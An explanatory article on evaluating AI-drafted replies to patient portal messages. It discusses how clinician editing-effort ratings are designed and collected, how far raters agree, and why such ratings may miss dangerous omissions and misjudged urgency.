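# Editing-effort ratings as a safety measure for AI-drafted messages to patients

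## How an AI-drafted message reaches a patient

Many hospitals in the United States now use language models, programs that generate text, to draft doctors' and nurses' replies to patients. A clinician should read each draft and fix any problems before sending it. Some researchers judge the drafts by asking clinicians whether they would have to change nothing, a little or a lot before sending one. Ratings on this editing-effort scale are easy to collect, but whether they show that a draft is safe depends on what goes into the draft, who looks at it and what can be wrong with it.

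AI-drafted messages reach patients through a patient portal, the secure website or app where patients and clinicians write to each other. Patients use it to ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90 percent of US health systems have a portal. Researchers at NYU Langone Health examined the records of 140 million patients and found that portal messages rose by 153 percent between 2020 and 2025, from 0.99 to 2.50 per patient per year according to HealthDay (2026). Over the same period, phone calls fell by only 6 percent and office visits returned to their usual level, so the messages added to existing work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 1,700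 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with significantly more work after hours. AI drafting is one attempt to reduce this workload.

### One message, step by step

Stanford Health Care ran an early five-week pilot in July and August 2023 with clinicians from primary care and from gastroenterology and hepatology. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up in enough detail to trace a single message through it.

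Suppose a patient writes that her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. The system first checks her message against its exclusion rules. Stanford's rules excluded messages that were not in English, had an attachment, or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. Her message passes and goes to software from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. GPT-3.5 Turbo then sorts it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, the written instructions for the drafting model. The system adds her message, the note from her last clinic visit, and some fields from her record (such as name, age, department and allergies) to the prompt. GPT-4, a more capable and more expensive model from OpenAI, then writes the draft.

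When a clinician opens the message, the draft appears with it, and she can start from the draft or from a blank reply. If she uses the draft, she can change as much or as little of it as she likes before sending it. On average, Stanford's clinicians used the draft for about a fifth of the replies where one was available. Whether or not they used it, they took roughly four and a half minutes from opening the message to sending the reply, including any time spent checking.

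Of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered, 9,621 had a draft. Exclusion rules account for 2,596 of the rest, and technical limits, such as a cap on prompt length, account for the other 627. By contrast, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the tool at a large health system in New York City produced a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that received no reply. The meaning of a figure given as a percentage of drafts therefore depends on which drafts were counted.

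The more important point for safety is that the model in Stanford's set-up received only one clinic note, the latest. An older note, a letter from an outside cardiologist or last Thursday's phone call with the nurse could affect the draft only if that note or one of the copied fields mentioned it. The article gives only examples of the fields, so it is unclear whether they included, say, a recent potassium level. If the dizzy patient had fainted on a similar drug two years earlier, and only the note from that visit recorded it, the draft would not take it into account. Her own doctor might remember the episode, but a colleague covering the inbox probably would not know about it.

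The models have changed a lot since then. Snider (2026) describes a health system that tested its drafting tool on 200 messages in August 2024, while moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and was using GPT-5.1 by April 2026. Error rates from 2023 may well overstate how often current models get facts wrong. But even a better model cannot use a note that nobody put in the prompt. The health system's prompt told the model to act as a provider "well acquainted with the patient". An instruction like that can make a draft sound as if it came from someone who knows the patient, whether or not the prompt includes the information such a person would have.

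### How common drafting is, and whether anyone leaves out the clinician

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) give the best national figure in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Using a survey of 2,203 nonfederal acute care hospitals, conducted from April to October 2025, they estimated that 42 percent of such hospitals used generative AI to produce portal messages. Of those users, 77 percent relied solely on tools from their health records vendor. Eliciting Insights, a market-research firm, surveyed executives at 120 health systems in 2026 and found that 36 percent of the systems used AI to draft replies, up 80 percent in a year, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). The two figures are compatible because the first counts hospitals and the second counts health systems,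 which may own dozens of hospitals, but the first comes from a far larger sample. Neither survey measured what share of the messages patients receive began as AI drafts.

AI tools now also draft messages other than replies. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses Epic's tool to draft the comments that clinicians attach to test results, and says the tool has helped its staff write more than 55,000 messages to patients.

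WashU, whose medical school shares a records system with BJC HealthCare, says its clinics don't send AI-drafted replies automatically, because a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards every draft. None of the other hospitals and vendors cited here describes a service that automatically answers a message addressed to a clinician. This is only weak evidence that no such service exists, because a clinic could use one without announcing it.

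Patients can already get answers from a chatbot without a clinician's involvement. Richwine and her co-authors found that 32 percent of hospitals had one in 2025. Epic's chatbot, Emmie, is built into the patient portal and immediately answers health questions using the patient's own chart, as Epic advertises in *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026). When Epic launched the conversational version in spring 2026, the care team could not see the transcripts, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). At one health system, Emmie's symptom checker advises patients whether to stay at home, book an appointment, or go to urgent or emergency care, according to Reid Health's *MyReid Patient Portal*. A patient who would once have written to the nurse about chest pain may now ask the chatbot instead. No reviewer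 sees the chatbot's answer before the patient does, and a programme that rates drafts in the clinicians' inbox will never sample it.

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, a clinic that sends a patient clinical information written by generative AI must disclose that AI wrote it and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" are exempt (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The act took effect on January 1, 2025 and lists no specific penalties (Duane Morris, 2024). It allows clinics to send unreviewed messages with these disclosures. A reviewed message is exempt even if the provider missed an error in it.

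### Three ways an error gets through

Here, a serious error is a false statement or omission in a draft that could lead to significant harm if the patient relied on it. Such an error can reach the patient by three routes, each illustrated below with an invented message.

In the simplest case, nobody checks the draft. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can have ibuprofen for a sore knee. The AI-drafted reply is yes, with food, but the combination raises his risk of serious bleeding. He receives the draft unchanged, perhaps because the clinic has switched on automatic sending or because a nurse with forty messages left clicks "send" without reading it.

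In the next case a reviewer, the clinician who decides what goes out, does read the draft. A woman two weeks out from a knee replacement asks if she can keep doing her exercises, and mentions that her calf is now swollen and tender. The draft says that gentle exercise is fine, explains how to ice the knee and wishes her well. The reviewer looks for errors, finds every sentence correct, and sends the draft unchanged. The reply should have told her to get the calf examined that day, because she may have a blood clot.

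A reviewer may also edit the draft but leave the error in. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis has finished a course of antibiotics and asks about restarting her methotrexate. Patients with her condition take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill. The draft tells her to go back to her "usual daily dose". The reviewer cuts an effusive opening, adds the date of her next blood test and corrects the clinic's phone number, but sends the message with the word "daily" still in it.

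Hospitals can compare each draft with the message that was sent, but the warfarin and calf replies look the same in that comparison because both were sent unedited. The log doesn't show whether a nurse never read the draft or a doctor read it carefully and agreed with it. The methotrexate reply appears to have been reviewed diligently because it has three edits, all of them improvements. A rule that a clinician must open every draft closes the first route, in which nobody reads the draft, but does little about the other two. The risk from those two depends on the miss rate, which is how often reviewers overlook an error in a draft they read. Measuring it requires an experiment.

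### What can be wrong with a draft

The warfarin and methotrexate drafts contain false statements, which are the errors people usually have in mind when they worry about language models. A reviewer can at least see a false statement on the page. The calf draft omits something the reply needed. To spot an omission, the reviewer has to work out what a good answer would contain, which is closer to writing the reply than to proofreading it. Hu and colleagues summarise a study in which ophthalmologists graded model answers to common eye questions. The answers the ophthalmologists marked down had wrong or missing information and unsuitable recommendations.

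Misjudged urgency overlaps with both but should be named separately. If the draft had told the woman to mention her calf at next week's appointment, it would have included the symptom but got the timing wrong, and her safety depends on the timing. A draft can also overstate urgency. Someone sent to the emergency department over a harmless bruise loses a night and gets a bill, and a clinic that sends many such replies teaches its patients to ignore the advice.

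Faults of tone mostly take up the reviewer's time, though they can do harm if a patient feels brushed off and stops writing. In one trial that Hu and colleagues cover, physicians found the drafts overly nice and too ready to suggest a visit. In another study in their review, two researchers compared model replies to 50 angry or unhappy messages with the clinicians' own. The model's replies were about three times as long, and the researchers thought some could escalate an already emotional exchange. A rating of editing effort reflects the time spent fixing tone whether or not the draft was dangerous, so a gushing paragraph that has to be rewritten may be rated as more effort than the methotrexate draft, which needed a one-word edit.

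### Proxy measures, sensitivity and positive predictive value

A proxy measure is something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe. Waist size is a proxy for body fat because it takes seconds to measure, unlike a scan, and usually, though not always, rises with body fat. Asking a clinician how much editing a draft needs is far quicker than measuring its danger directly, which would require someone to check the draft against the whole record and work out what would happen to a patient who believed it. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 messages on a four-point version of the editing-effort scale, and cautioned that their results did not establish clinical safety.

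To see how well a proxy works, treat it as an alarm. Say that a rating of "major editing" is the alarm and a serious error is the fire. Here are invented figures for 1,000 drafts:

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "major" | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rated "minor" or "none" | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of drafts with a serious error that were rated "major", here 30 of 40, or 75 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of drafts rated "major" that had a serious error, here 30 of 100, or 30 percent. The ten drafts at the lower left are the most dangerous, because they had a serious error but were rated as nearly ready to send.

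Sensitivity takes more work to measure than positive predictive value. A team can calculate the positive predictive value by closely reviewing only the 100 drafts rated "major". To estimate sensitivity, it must also search the other 900, or a representative sample of them, for errors that the raters did not flag.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common errors are, even if the raters behave exactly as before. Suppose a better model cuts serious errors from 40 per 1,000 drafts to 4. The raters still flag three-quarters of the errors, or 3, and also rate about 73 harmless drafts "major". Positive predictive value drops from 30 percent to about 4 percent, while sensitivity stays the same. A positive predictive value measured at one hospital, or with last year's model, may therefore not apply to another hospital or a newer model.

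Real screens can look worse than the invented one. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested tools that look for signs of danger in text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One screen had a sensitivity of 0.855. Per 1,000 messages, it missed 12 hazards and raised 729 alerts, so clinicians would have to read nearly three-quarters of the messages. That works out to about 83 hazards per 1,000 messages, of which the screen caught 71, so its positive predictive value was just under 10 percent.

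## Writing and running an editing-effort scale

Clinicians and researchers have no standard way of asking how much a draft needs changing. In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported no consensus on how to evaluate AI-drafted replies, and in October 2026, Cao and colleagues still found no standard grading framework. Each team therefore writes its own question, and small differences in wording change what the answers mean.

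An early study from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston is a good model, partly because its faults are instructive. Chen, Guevara and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, and a shorter 2024 article in The Lancet Digital Health, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. The results are out of date because they describe GPT-4 in 2023, but the questionnaire is less dated.

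### The Boston oncology study

An oncologist on the team wrote a few example cases, each with a message from the patient, and GPT-4 produced more in the same style, for a total of 100. The oncologist then corrected the cases until they were clinically realistic. Half of the imaginary patients were on active cancer treatment. Each case listed the patient's age, gender, diagnosis, past illnesses, treatments and medications, and summarised the latest oncology visit. In one case, a 55-year-old man two weeks into chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer writes that he is unusually tired and asks whether he should be concerned. In a separate session, GPT-4 drafted a reply to each message.

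Six radiation oncologists each first answered 26 messages from scratch. Each then received 26 new cases with GPT-4's drafts attached, edited every draft until it was fit to send, and answered seven questions about it. Fifty-six of the 100 drafts received ratings from two doctors and the other 44 from one, for a total of 156 ratings.

The editing question had three possible answers: "Acceptable with no modifications", "Acceptable with modifications" and "Unacceptable (Major modifications or rewrite required)". In two separate questions, the doctor estimated how likely the unedited draft was to cause harm (high, medium or low) and, if it did, how bad the harm would be (none, mild, moderate, severe or death). The other questions covered the difficulty of the message, the seriousness of the patient's condition, the time saved, and whether the doctor thought an AI or a human had written the draft.

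In 91 of the 156 ratings (58 percent), the doctor saw no need for changes. In 128 (82 percent), the doctor rated the likelihood of harm as low. Doctors foresaw severe harm in 11 ratings and death in one, together 7.7 percent. (The preprint's abstract mistakenly gives this total as 11 instead of 12.) In 120 ratings, the doctor thought the draft had made them more efficient, so at least 29 of those ratings were for drafts the doctor thought still needed changes.

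The 7.7 percent is a share of ratings, but Hu and colleagues treat it as a share of drafts when they write that about 7 percent of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. No draft had more than two raters, so the 12 ratings came from between six and twelve drafts. The figure also isn't the chance that a patient comes to serious harm, because the doctors rated the extent of harm assuming that harm had occurred. A doctor could consistently tick "low" for likelihood and "death" for extent.

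### Other wordings

In *Prompt engineering on leveraging large language models in generating response to InBasket messages* (Yan, Knapp, Leong and colleagues, 2024), five primary care physicians at Sutter Health, a Californian health system, chose whether to send, edit or reject each draft. The study counted both "send" and "edit" as acceptance. After three rounds of rewriting the prompt, acceptance on a set of 200 messages rose from 62 to 84 percent. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many drafts were ready to send. Even the methotrexate draft with the word "daily" in it would count as accepted, because a physician could edit it.

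Scott, Muncey and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Urology Patient In-Basket Messages*. Five urologists judged whether ChatGPT's replies to 100 real messages could go to the patient, and found 47 percent acceptable, with 56 percent for easy questions and 34 percent for difficult ones. Under this standard, a draft that needs one sentence changed fails along with a draft that is unusable. Scott's 47 percent and Yan's 84 percent do not show that one model was nearly twice as good, because Scott's figure covers the top level of the Boston scale and Yan's covers roughly the top two.

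*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used a much lower standard. Sixteen primary care physicians judged whether each reply was better than starting from a blank page. They called 69 percent of the model's drafts usable, mostly because editing them would be quicker than starting afresh. That standard is sensible for a manager deciding whether the tool saves work, but a draft can meet it and still be dangerous.

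The same physicians rated replies that clinicians had written to the same patients, without knowing which replies were AI drafts, and called only 65 percent of the clinicians' replies usable. Without that comparison, a reader might blame the model for the 31 percent of AI drafts that were not rated usable. A clinic can make the same comparison with little extra work by mixing some of its own clinicians' past replies into the sample.

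Researchers have tried other measures on discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had two clinicians at a Dutch hospital say whether they would trust each summary for routine use. Both trusted 249 of the 292 AI-written summaries, both rejected nine, and they disagreed on the other 34. This too gives three levels, but the middle one means two people disagreed, whereas on the Boston scale it means one person wanted changes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) uses the amount of text that changed in editing instead of an opinion about it.

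All these scales probably derive from research on machine translation, though this is a guess, since neither Chen nor Cao cites that work. Translators often correct a machine's output instead of translating from scratch, a practice called post-editing, and researchers have long asked them to rate the effort involved. Their scales typically run from a sentence that is usable as it is to one that is quicker to retranslate. Post-editing differs from editing patient messages in a way that matters for safety, because a translator can check for omissions against the original text, which contains everything the translation should convey, while a clinician has no such text to check a draft against.

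### Anchors for each level

An anchor is a description or example that defines a point on a scale. Without one, each clinician interprets "minor editing" according to what they are used to. The most practical wording among these studies is in the supplement to *Research through Evaluation (RtE) for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, a paper on messages from men with prostate cancer. The scale has four levels: "Would use this without editing", "Minor (<1 minute) editing", "Major editing" and "Would not use this".

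The one-minute limit makes disagreements between raters concrete. In an earlier round of the same study, two clinicians scored the need for extensive editing from 0 to 5, and their averages for the model's replies were 3.5 and 2.0. Averages like these don't show whether the stricter clinician saw more faults or disliked the style.

"Major editing" and "would not use this" are also worth separating, because a team can merge two levels afterwards but can't split a combined one. The Boston scale merged them and also combined effort with acceptability. The methotrexate draft doesn't fit that scale well because it is plainly unacceptable, yet needs neither major modifications nor a rewrite. One careful doctor might tick the middle level and another the bottom one. It is cleaner to have the levels describe only effort and to record danger elsewhere on the form.

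Written definitions leave some cases borderline, so each level needs a few real drafts as examples. The prostate cancer supplement includes some that could be used. One man wrote that his urine stream had fallen to a dribble at night after his first radiation treatment. The model's draft recommended drinking enough water, bladder training and an over-the-counter medicine, and the clinicians rated it "major editing". The care team's own reply asked whether he felt he was emptying his bladder completely, and it needed no editing.

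Another man asked whether to restart tamsulosin, a drug for urinary symptoms, after cataract surgery. The draft told him to take one tablet each evening and was rated as needing minor editing. The care team's reply told him how to wean himself off the drug. It was rated "would not use this", although its average score for correctness was 4.7 out of 5, the same as the draft's. An anchor like this shows raters that a reply can get the lowest rating without containing a factual mistake.

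A clinic should choose most of its anchors from its own messages, and include some where the editing effort doesn't match the danger. The methotrexate draft could anchor "minor", and a harmless reply surrounded by five paragraphs of sympathy could anchor "major". The clinic should exclude anchor drafts from the sample that clinicians then rate.

The instructions also need to define what counts as an edit. The drafts in the Boston study opened with "Dear [Patient's Name]" and ended with another blank for the doctor's name, so none could be sent unedited. A simple rule is to ignore blanks that the software would fill in. Checking is harder to classify, because a draft that quotes a potassium level may need no editing but take two minutes to verify. Cao and colleagues warn that a low editing rating doesn't necessarily mean less work. The form can record checking time separately.

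The team should report how many drafts received each rating, as well as the average. On the four-point scale used by Cao and colleagues, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, and drafts from two systems run by the researchers' own institution averaged about 1.4. About 28 percent of the ratings for Epic's drafts were "no editing", compared with about 70 percent for the other two systems. These shares are more informative than the averages, because very different sets of drafts can have the same average. If 60 of 100 drafts score 1 and 40 score 2, the average is 1.4. It is also about 1.4 if 87 score 1 and 13 score 4, but those 13 drafts would be a concern for the clinic.

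### How much of the record raters see

In the Boston study, each doctor saw a short summary of the case, and there was no other record of the patient. Giving raters only a summary keeps the task quick and gives them all the same information. In a real clinic, though, a rater who sees only the model's input can't tell when the draft fails to account for something elsewhere in the chart.

Small and colleagues dealt with this by dropping messages that physicians couldn't judge without outside context, such as laboratory values or medication names. They dropped 53 of the 112 messages they reviewed for their first survey and 146 of 464 for their second. This was fair to the raters, but it removed many of the messages where a draft most needs the patient's record, so their results don't measure how the model did on those.

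Cao's raters could open the patient's record as they would at work, so one of them could object that a draft mentioned a medication that wasn't in the chart. In another case, all three systems recommended a prostate blood test every six months, which sounded reasonable but was wrong for that patient. A rater who saw only the message and the draft would probably have missed both problems.

Full chart access is slower, and it gives raters the benefit of hindsight when the messages are old. A chart opened in June may contain an April scan that explains a complaint the patient made in March. Models can benefit from hindsight too, and Cao and colleagues confirmed that one reply used information that arrived after the patient had written. For future studies, they propose saving a copy of the record when each message arrives. The model should draft from that copy, and it makes sense for the raters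 to judge from it as well.

### Rating before or after editing

The doctors in Chen's study edited each draft before rating it, so their ratings reflected the work they had done rather than a prediction of it. The team also had the original and edited versions of every message, which let them compare the ratings with the edits. This approach took time, because each doctor had to prepare 26 replies fit to send.

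Rating without editing is faster, so the same clinicians can cover more drafts. But a clinician who is only rating may skim, and omissions are the errors most likely to be missed when skimming. A workable compromise is to have clinicians rate every draft and edit a random quarter of them. If the ratings for the edited quarter are markedly worse, the quick ratings are too generous.

Whichever order the team chooses, raters can read the patient's message and note in a line or two what a good reply must contain before they open the draft. They can then check the draft against their note. For the woman with the swollen calf, a rater who has already written "needs to be seen today" is more likely to notice that this advice is missing from a draft with three correct sentences about ice and exercise. Nobody in the Boston study did this, and how much it would help is unknown.

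### Hiding the author

People judge a text differently when they think they know who wrote it. Hu and colleagues describe a urology study in which volunteers rated replies labelled as human as more empathetic than replies labelled as a chatbot's. Hiding the author from raters keeps this bias out of the ratings, whether it favours humans or chatbots.

Masking a draft's source is hard to do well. Chen and colleagues didn't tell the doctors where the drafts came from, but the doctors guessed "AI" in 69 percent of ratings. All the drafts they edited came from GPT-4, with no human replies mixed in. The drafts also averaged 169 words, while the doctors' own replies averaged 34. A team that mixes in clinicians' replies should remove signatures and unfilled blanks, and should ask raters to guess the author to check how well the masking worked.

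The argument against masking, or hiding a draft's source from reviewers, is that reviewers in daily use know that a machine wrote the draft. Masked ratings are therefore a better guide to the text than to how clinicians will treat it. Masking is still worthwhile for comparing two models, or a model with the clinic's own staff.

### Two raters per draft, and Cohen's kappa

Two clinicians often disagree about the same draft, and a single rating conceals this. The raters' profession also matters. The nurse in Cao's study frequently commented that the treating physician should see a reply before anyone sent it, and on average rated the messages as more difficult than the other raters did. If nurses handle the inbox, a panel of only doctors will misrepresent the effort involved. Volunteers may be unusual too. Small and colleagues emailed 1,189 addresses to recruit their 16 physicians.

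The obvious way to report agreement is the percentage of drafts on which two raters gave the same answer. But this looks impressive whenever one answer dominates. Two raters who tick "none" for a random 90 percent of drafts, without reading any, will agree about 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

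It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Here are invented ratings of 100 drafts by two clinicians:

| | Second rater: none | Second rater: minor | Second rater: major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: none | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| First rater: minor | 9 | 16 | 5 | 30 |
| First rater: major | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

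They agree on 50 + 16 + 3 = 69 drafts, so observed agreement is 0.69. Each chose "none" for 60 percent of drafts, "minor" for 30 percent and "major" for 10 percent. They would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46 of the drafts by chance. Kappa is (0.69 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.43.

That calculation treats a disagreement between "none" and "minor" the same as one between "none" and "major". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. If a disagreement of one level counts half as much as a disagreement of two, weighted kappa for this table is 0.48.

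The raters agreed on only three of the 17 drafts that at least one of them called "major". This is the most worrying result in the table, and neither number shows it. If a "major" rating is the warning sign, whether a draft gets flagged depends heavily on who is on duty. A team should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa.

Kappa can also make agreement look poor when raters usually give the same answer. In the Dutch discharge summary study, the two clinicians gave the same answer on trust for 258 of the 292 AI-written summaries, or 88 percent. If both were equally inclined to say yes, kappa is only 0.28, because nearly all the answers were yes and chance alone would produce 84 percent agreement. For their five-point quality scores, which also bunched at one end, Mehri and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently. Its simpler version for yes-or-no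 answers gives 0.86 for the trust question, so the same answers can look like poor or excellent agreement depending on the formula. Ratings of a good drafting model will bunch in the same way, which is another reason to print the table.

Agreement between raters about drafts has ranged from moderate to almost nil. Cao and colleagues report an average weighted kappa of 0.53 for overall quality but only 0.25 for correctness, although raters were often within a point of each other. Small and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.012 for whether a draft was usable. On both measures, 0 means no agreement beyond chance, so in the second study one physician's verdict on a draft barely predicted a colleague's. The question that study asked may partly explain the result, since whether a draft is better than starting from a blank page depends on how fast the physician writes.

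Clear instructions probably help raters agree. When two physicians labelled the content of 50 replies for Chen and colleagues, kappa was at least 0.75 for all ten labels. Their written guidelines settled borderline cases. For instance, telling a patient to come in if things get worse did not count as recommending an urgent visit. An editing-effort scale may never reach that level of agreement, because judging how much work a reply needs is harder than labelling what it contains, but its instructions can also include rules for borderline cases.

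If the budget doesn't allow two raters for every draft, both can rate a random subset, as long as the team chooses it before seeing any ratings. The raters should work separately, and the team should calculate agreement before anyone discusses the results. A third clinician can then settle disagreements, as in a study of adolescents' messages that Hu and colleagues cover.

### Why harm needs its own question

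Many evaluations of medical language models use physicians' satisfaction as a stand-in for quality, according to *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026). An editing-effort rating is close to a satisfaction rating, so the form needs a separate question about danger to the patient.

Scott's urologists scored harmfulness on a single five-point scale, which is quick but hard to interpret. A 3 could mean a likely mild rash or a remote chance of death. Chen and colleagues avoided this by asking separately about the likelihood and extent of harm. With two answers, a team can pick out drafts that could plausibly lead to severe harm or death. Such drafts have a serious error even if the rater thinks the outcome unlikely.

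The Boston questions need to be more precise. "High", "medium" and "low" had no numbers, and the doctors had to decide whether to count the chance that a patient would ignore the advice. Raters should assume that the patient reads the message exactly as written and follows it. The levels of extent also need definitions. "Severe", for example, could be defined as a hospital admission or lasting injury.

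Raters should record what is wrong with a draft as well as how bad it is. Most of the harmful drafts in the Boston study got the urgency of the case wrong or conveyed it badly, and errors of medical fact were less often the cause. Someone trying to improve the prompt can't learn this from a harm score alone. A short list of faults (false statement, omission, wrong urgency, tone) with room for a comment is enough.

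The harm questions should come before the editing question, because someone who has just ticked "acceptable with no modifications" may be reluctant to add that the same draft could kill the patient. The doctors in Chen's study were asked the editing question first.

### A form filled in for one draft

The form below applies these choices to the draft reply to the woman with the swollen calf, who had asked about her exercises two weeks after a knee replacement. The draft reads: "Gentle exercise is a great way to support your recovery, so please keep going. Ice your knee for 15 minutes after each session. Wishing you a smooth recovery!" The likelihood bands are suggestions, and a clinic could set others.

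| Question | Rater's answer |
|---|---|
| Which record did you use? | Copy of the full chart, saved when her message arrived |
| Before opening the draft: what must the reply contain? | Calf needs examining today, could be a clot. Emergency services if breathless or chest pain. No exercises until seen. |
| If she follows the draft exactly, how bad could the harm be? (none, mild, moderate, severe, death) | Death |
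| How likely is she to come to harm? (low: under 1 in 100; medium: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10; high: over 1 in 10) | Medium |
| What is wrong with the draft? (false statement, omission, wrong urgency, tone, nothing) | Omission, wrong urgency. Ignores the calf completely. |
| How much editing does it need? (none; minor, under a minute; major; would not use) | Minor. Delete the first sentence, add two. |
| How long did you spend checking the record? | 1 minute |
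| Who do you think wrote it? (AI, clinician) | AI |

A second rater who overlooks the calf might tick "none" for both harm and editing. The third clinician would then decide that the draft has a serious error, but the team should keep the second form unchanged. If a rater looking for faults missed this one, a reviewer clearing the inbox at the end of a shift could miss it too.

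## What an editing rating says about safety

If a hospital takes "no editing" to mean "safe to send", a rater who overlooks the swollen calf lets that draft through to the patient. Whether the rating is a useful safety measure depends on how often clinicians see nothing to change in a dangerous draft. A single miss doesn't rule it out, since every medical test misses some disease. None of the editing-effort studies described so far measured how often this happens, but the totals from the Boston study put some limits on it.

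### The case for trusting the rating

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes a program that compares a draft with an expert's reply and counts the content a clinician would have to add or delete. If additions and deletions carry equal weight, an unwanted pleasantry lowers a draft's score as much as a missing warning about a blood clot, even though a clinician can tell that the missing warning is more serious.

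Some of this knowledge is very local. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered common questions about cataract surgery, writing some answers from scratch and correcting GPT-4o drafts for others. One explained that city patients swim in pools while villagers swim in borewells, so the advice about swimming after surgery must differ. Another noticed that a draft told patients to fast for six hours before surgery. That suits a general anaesthetic, but surgeons usually remove cataracts under a local anaesthetic, for which two hours is enough.

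The editing question is also quick, because the clinician has to read the draft anyway and then only ticks a box, but asking directly about danger can be nearly as quick. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis checked notes drafted by an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and writes it up. They looked for four kinds of error and rated how dangerous each one was. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds.

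The best evidence for the inference comes from the Boston oncology study. Chen and colleagues measured each draft's edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited reply. Doctors made larger edits to drafts they judged unacceptable or more harmful. The researchers concluded that the doctors had spotted the bad drafts and were more likely to correct them, and therefore suggested that hospitals might monitor edit distance.

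### One doctor gave both answers

The same doctor edited the draft and judged its harm, which weakens this finding. If she missed an error, she left it in the reply and also rated the draft as harmless, so her edits and her rating agreed even though both were wrong.

The link between doctors' edits and their harm ratings shows that they act on the dangers they see, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many they miss. Suppose ten of 100 drafts contain a serious error and a doctor notices four of the errors. She rewrites those four drafts and marks them as harmful, but leaves the other six alone and marks them as safe. Her edits match her harm ratings perfectly, and they would match just as well if she had noticed all ten errors or only one.

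Two other things could strengthen the link between editing and harm ratings without making editing a better measure of safety. The doctors answered the harm questions after editing, so a doctor who had just rewritten a draft had a reason to call it harmful. Edit distance also partly reflects something other than danger, because it was higher when doctors believed that an AI had written the draft. Suspicion may have made them edit more, or the clumsiest drafts may have been the easiest to recognise as AI-written.

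The Boston team could partly test this with its existing data. For the 56 drafts with two raters, it could compare one doctor's edits with the other doctor's harm rating. If the two were still linked, one doctor's consistency with herself could not explain the link. The evidence would still be imperfect, because two oncologists who read the same short summary may overlook the same problem.

### What the published totals allow

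An editing rating can be treated as a diagnostic test, as in the invented example of 1,000 drafts, where the alarm was a rating of "major". The Boston totals suit a lower threshold, where any request for changes counts as the alarm. Doctors asked for changes in 65 of the 156 ratings. In 28 ratings, they did not put the likelihood of harm as low. Chen and colleagues give these totals separately, without saying how many ratings fell into both groups, but the totals restrict what each cell of the table can contain:

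| | Likelihood of harm not rated low | Likelihood of harm rated low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes wanted | 0 to 28 | 37 to 65 | 65 |
| No changes wanted | 0 to 28 | 63 to 91 | 91 |
| Total | 28 | 128 | 156 |

The top row limits the positive predictive value. Even if all 28 worrying ratings were among the 65 that asked for changes, the other 37 (57 percent) would still concern drafts that the doctor thought unlikely to harm anyone. Doctors foresaw severe harm or death in only 12 ratings, which could make up at most 18 percent of the 65.

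The bottom row matters more to a hospital that wants to send drafts unedited. Of the 91 "no changes" ratings, between 0 and 28 went to drafts that the same doctor did not rate as having a low likelihood of harm, and between 0 and 12 went to drafts that could cause severe harm or death. If the editing answer were unrelated to harm, about seven of those 12 would have fallen among the 91 by chance. The true number is probably lower, given the link with edit distance and doctors' likely reluctance to call a draft dangerous just after approving it.

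For the same reason, a low number in that cell would prove little. The columns record what the doctors believed about harm, but testing the rating requires columns for actual errors in the draft. The rating's sensitivity to those errors is unknown. Its sensitivity to harm the doctors perceived is probably high, though these totals allow anything from 0 to 100 percent.

A hospital could report the negative predictive value, which is the share of drafts rated "no editing" that turned out to be safe. This directly measures whether such drafts are safe to send, but when errors are rare it can be high even if the ratings are poor. In the invented example, 890 of the 900 drafts not rated "major", or 98.9 percent, had no serious error. Raters who assigned "major" at random would have scored 96 percent, because only 4 percent of all the drafts had a serious error. The ratings in the example also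 missed a quarter of the serious errors, despite the 98.9 percent figure.

### What an independent check would add

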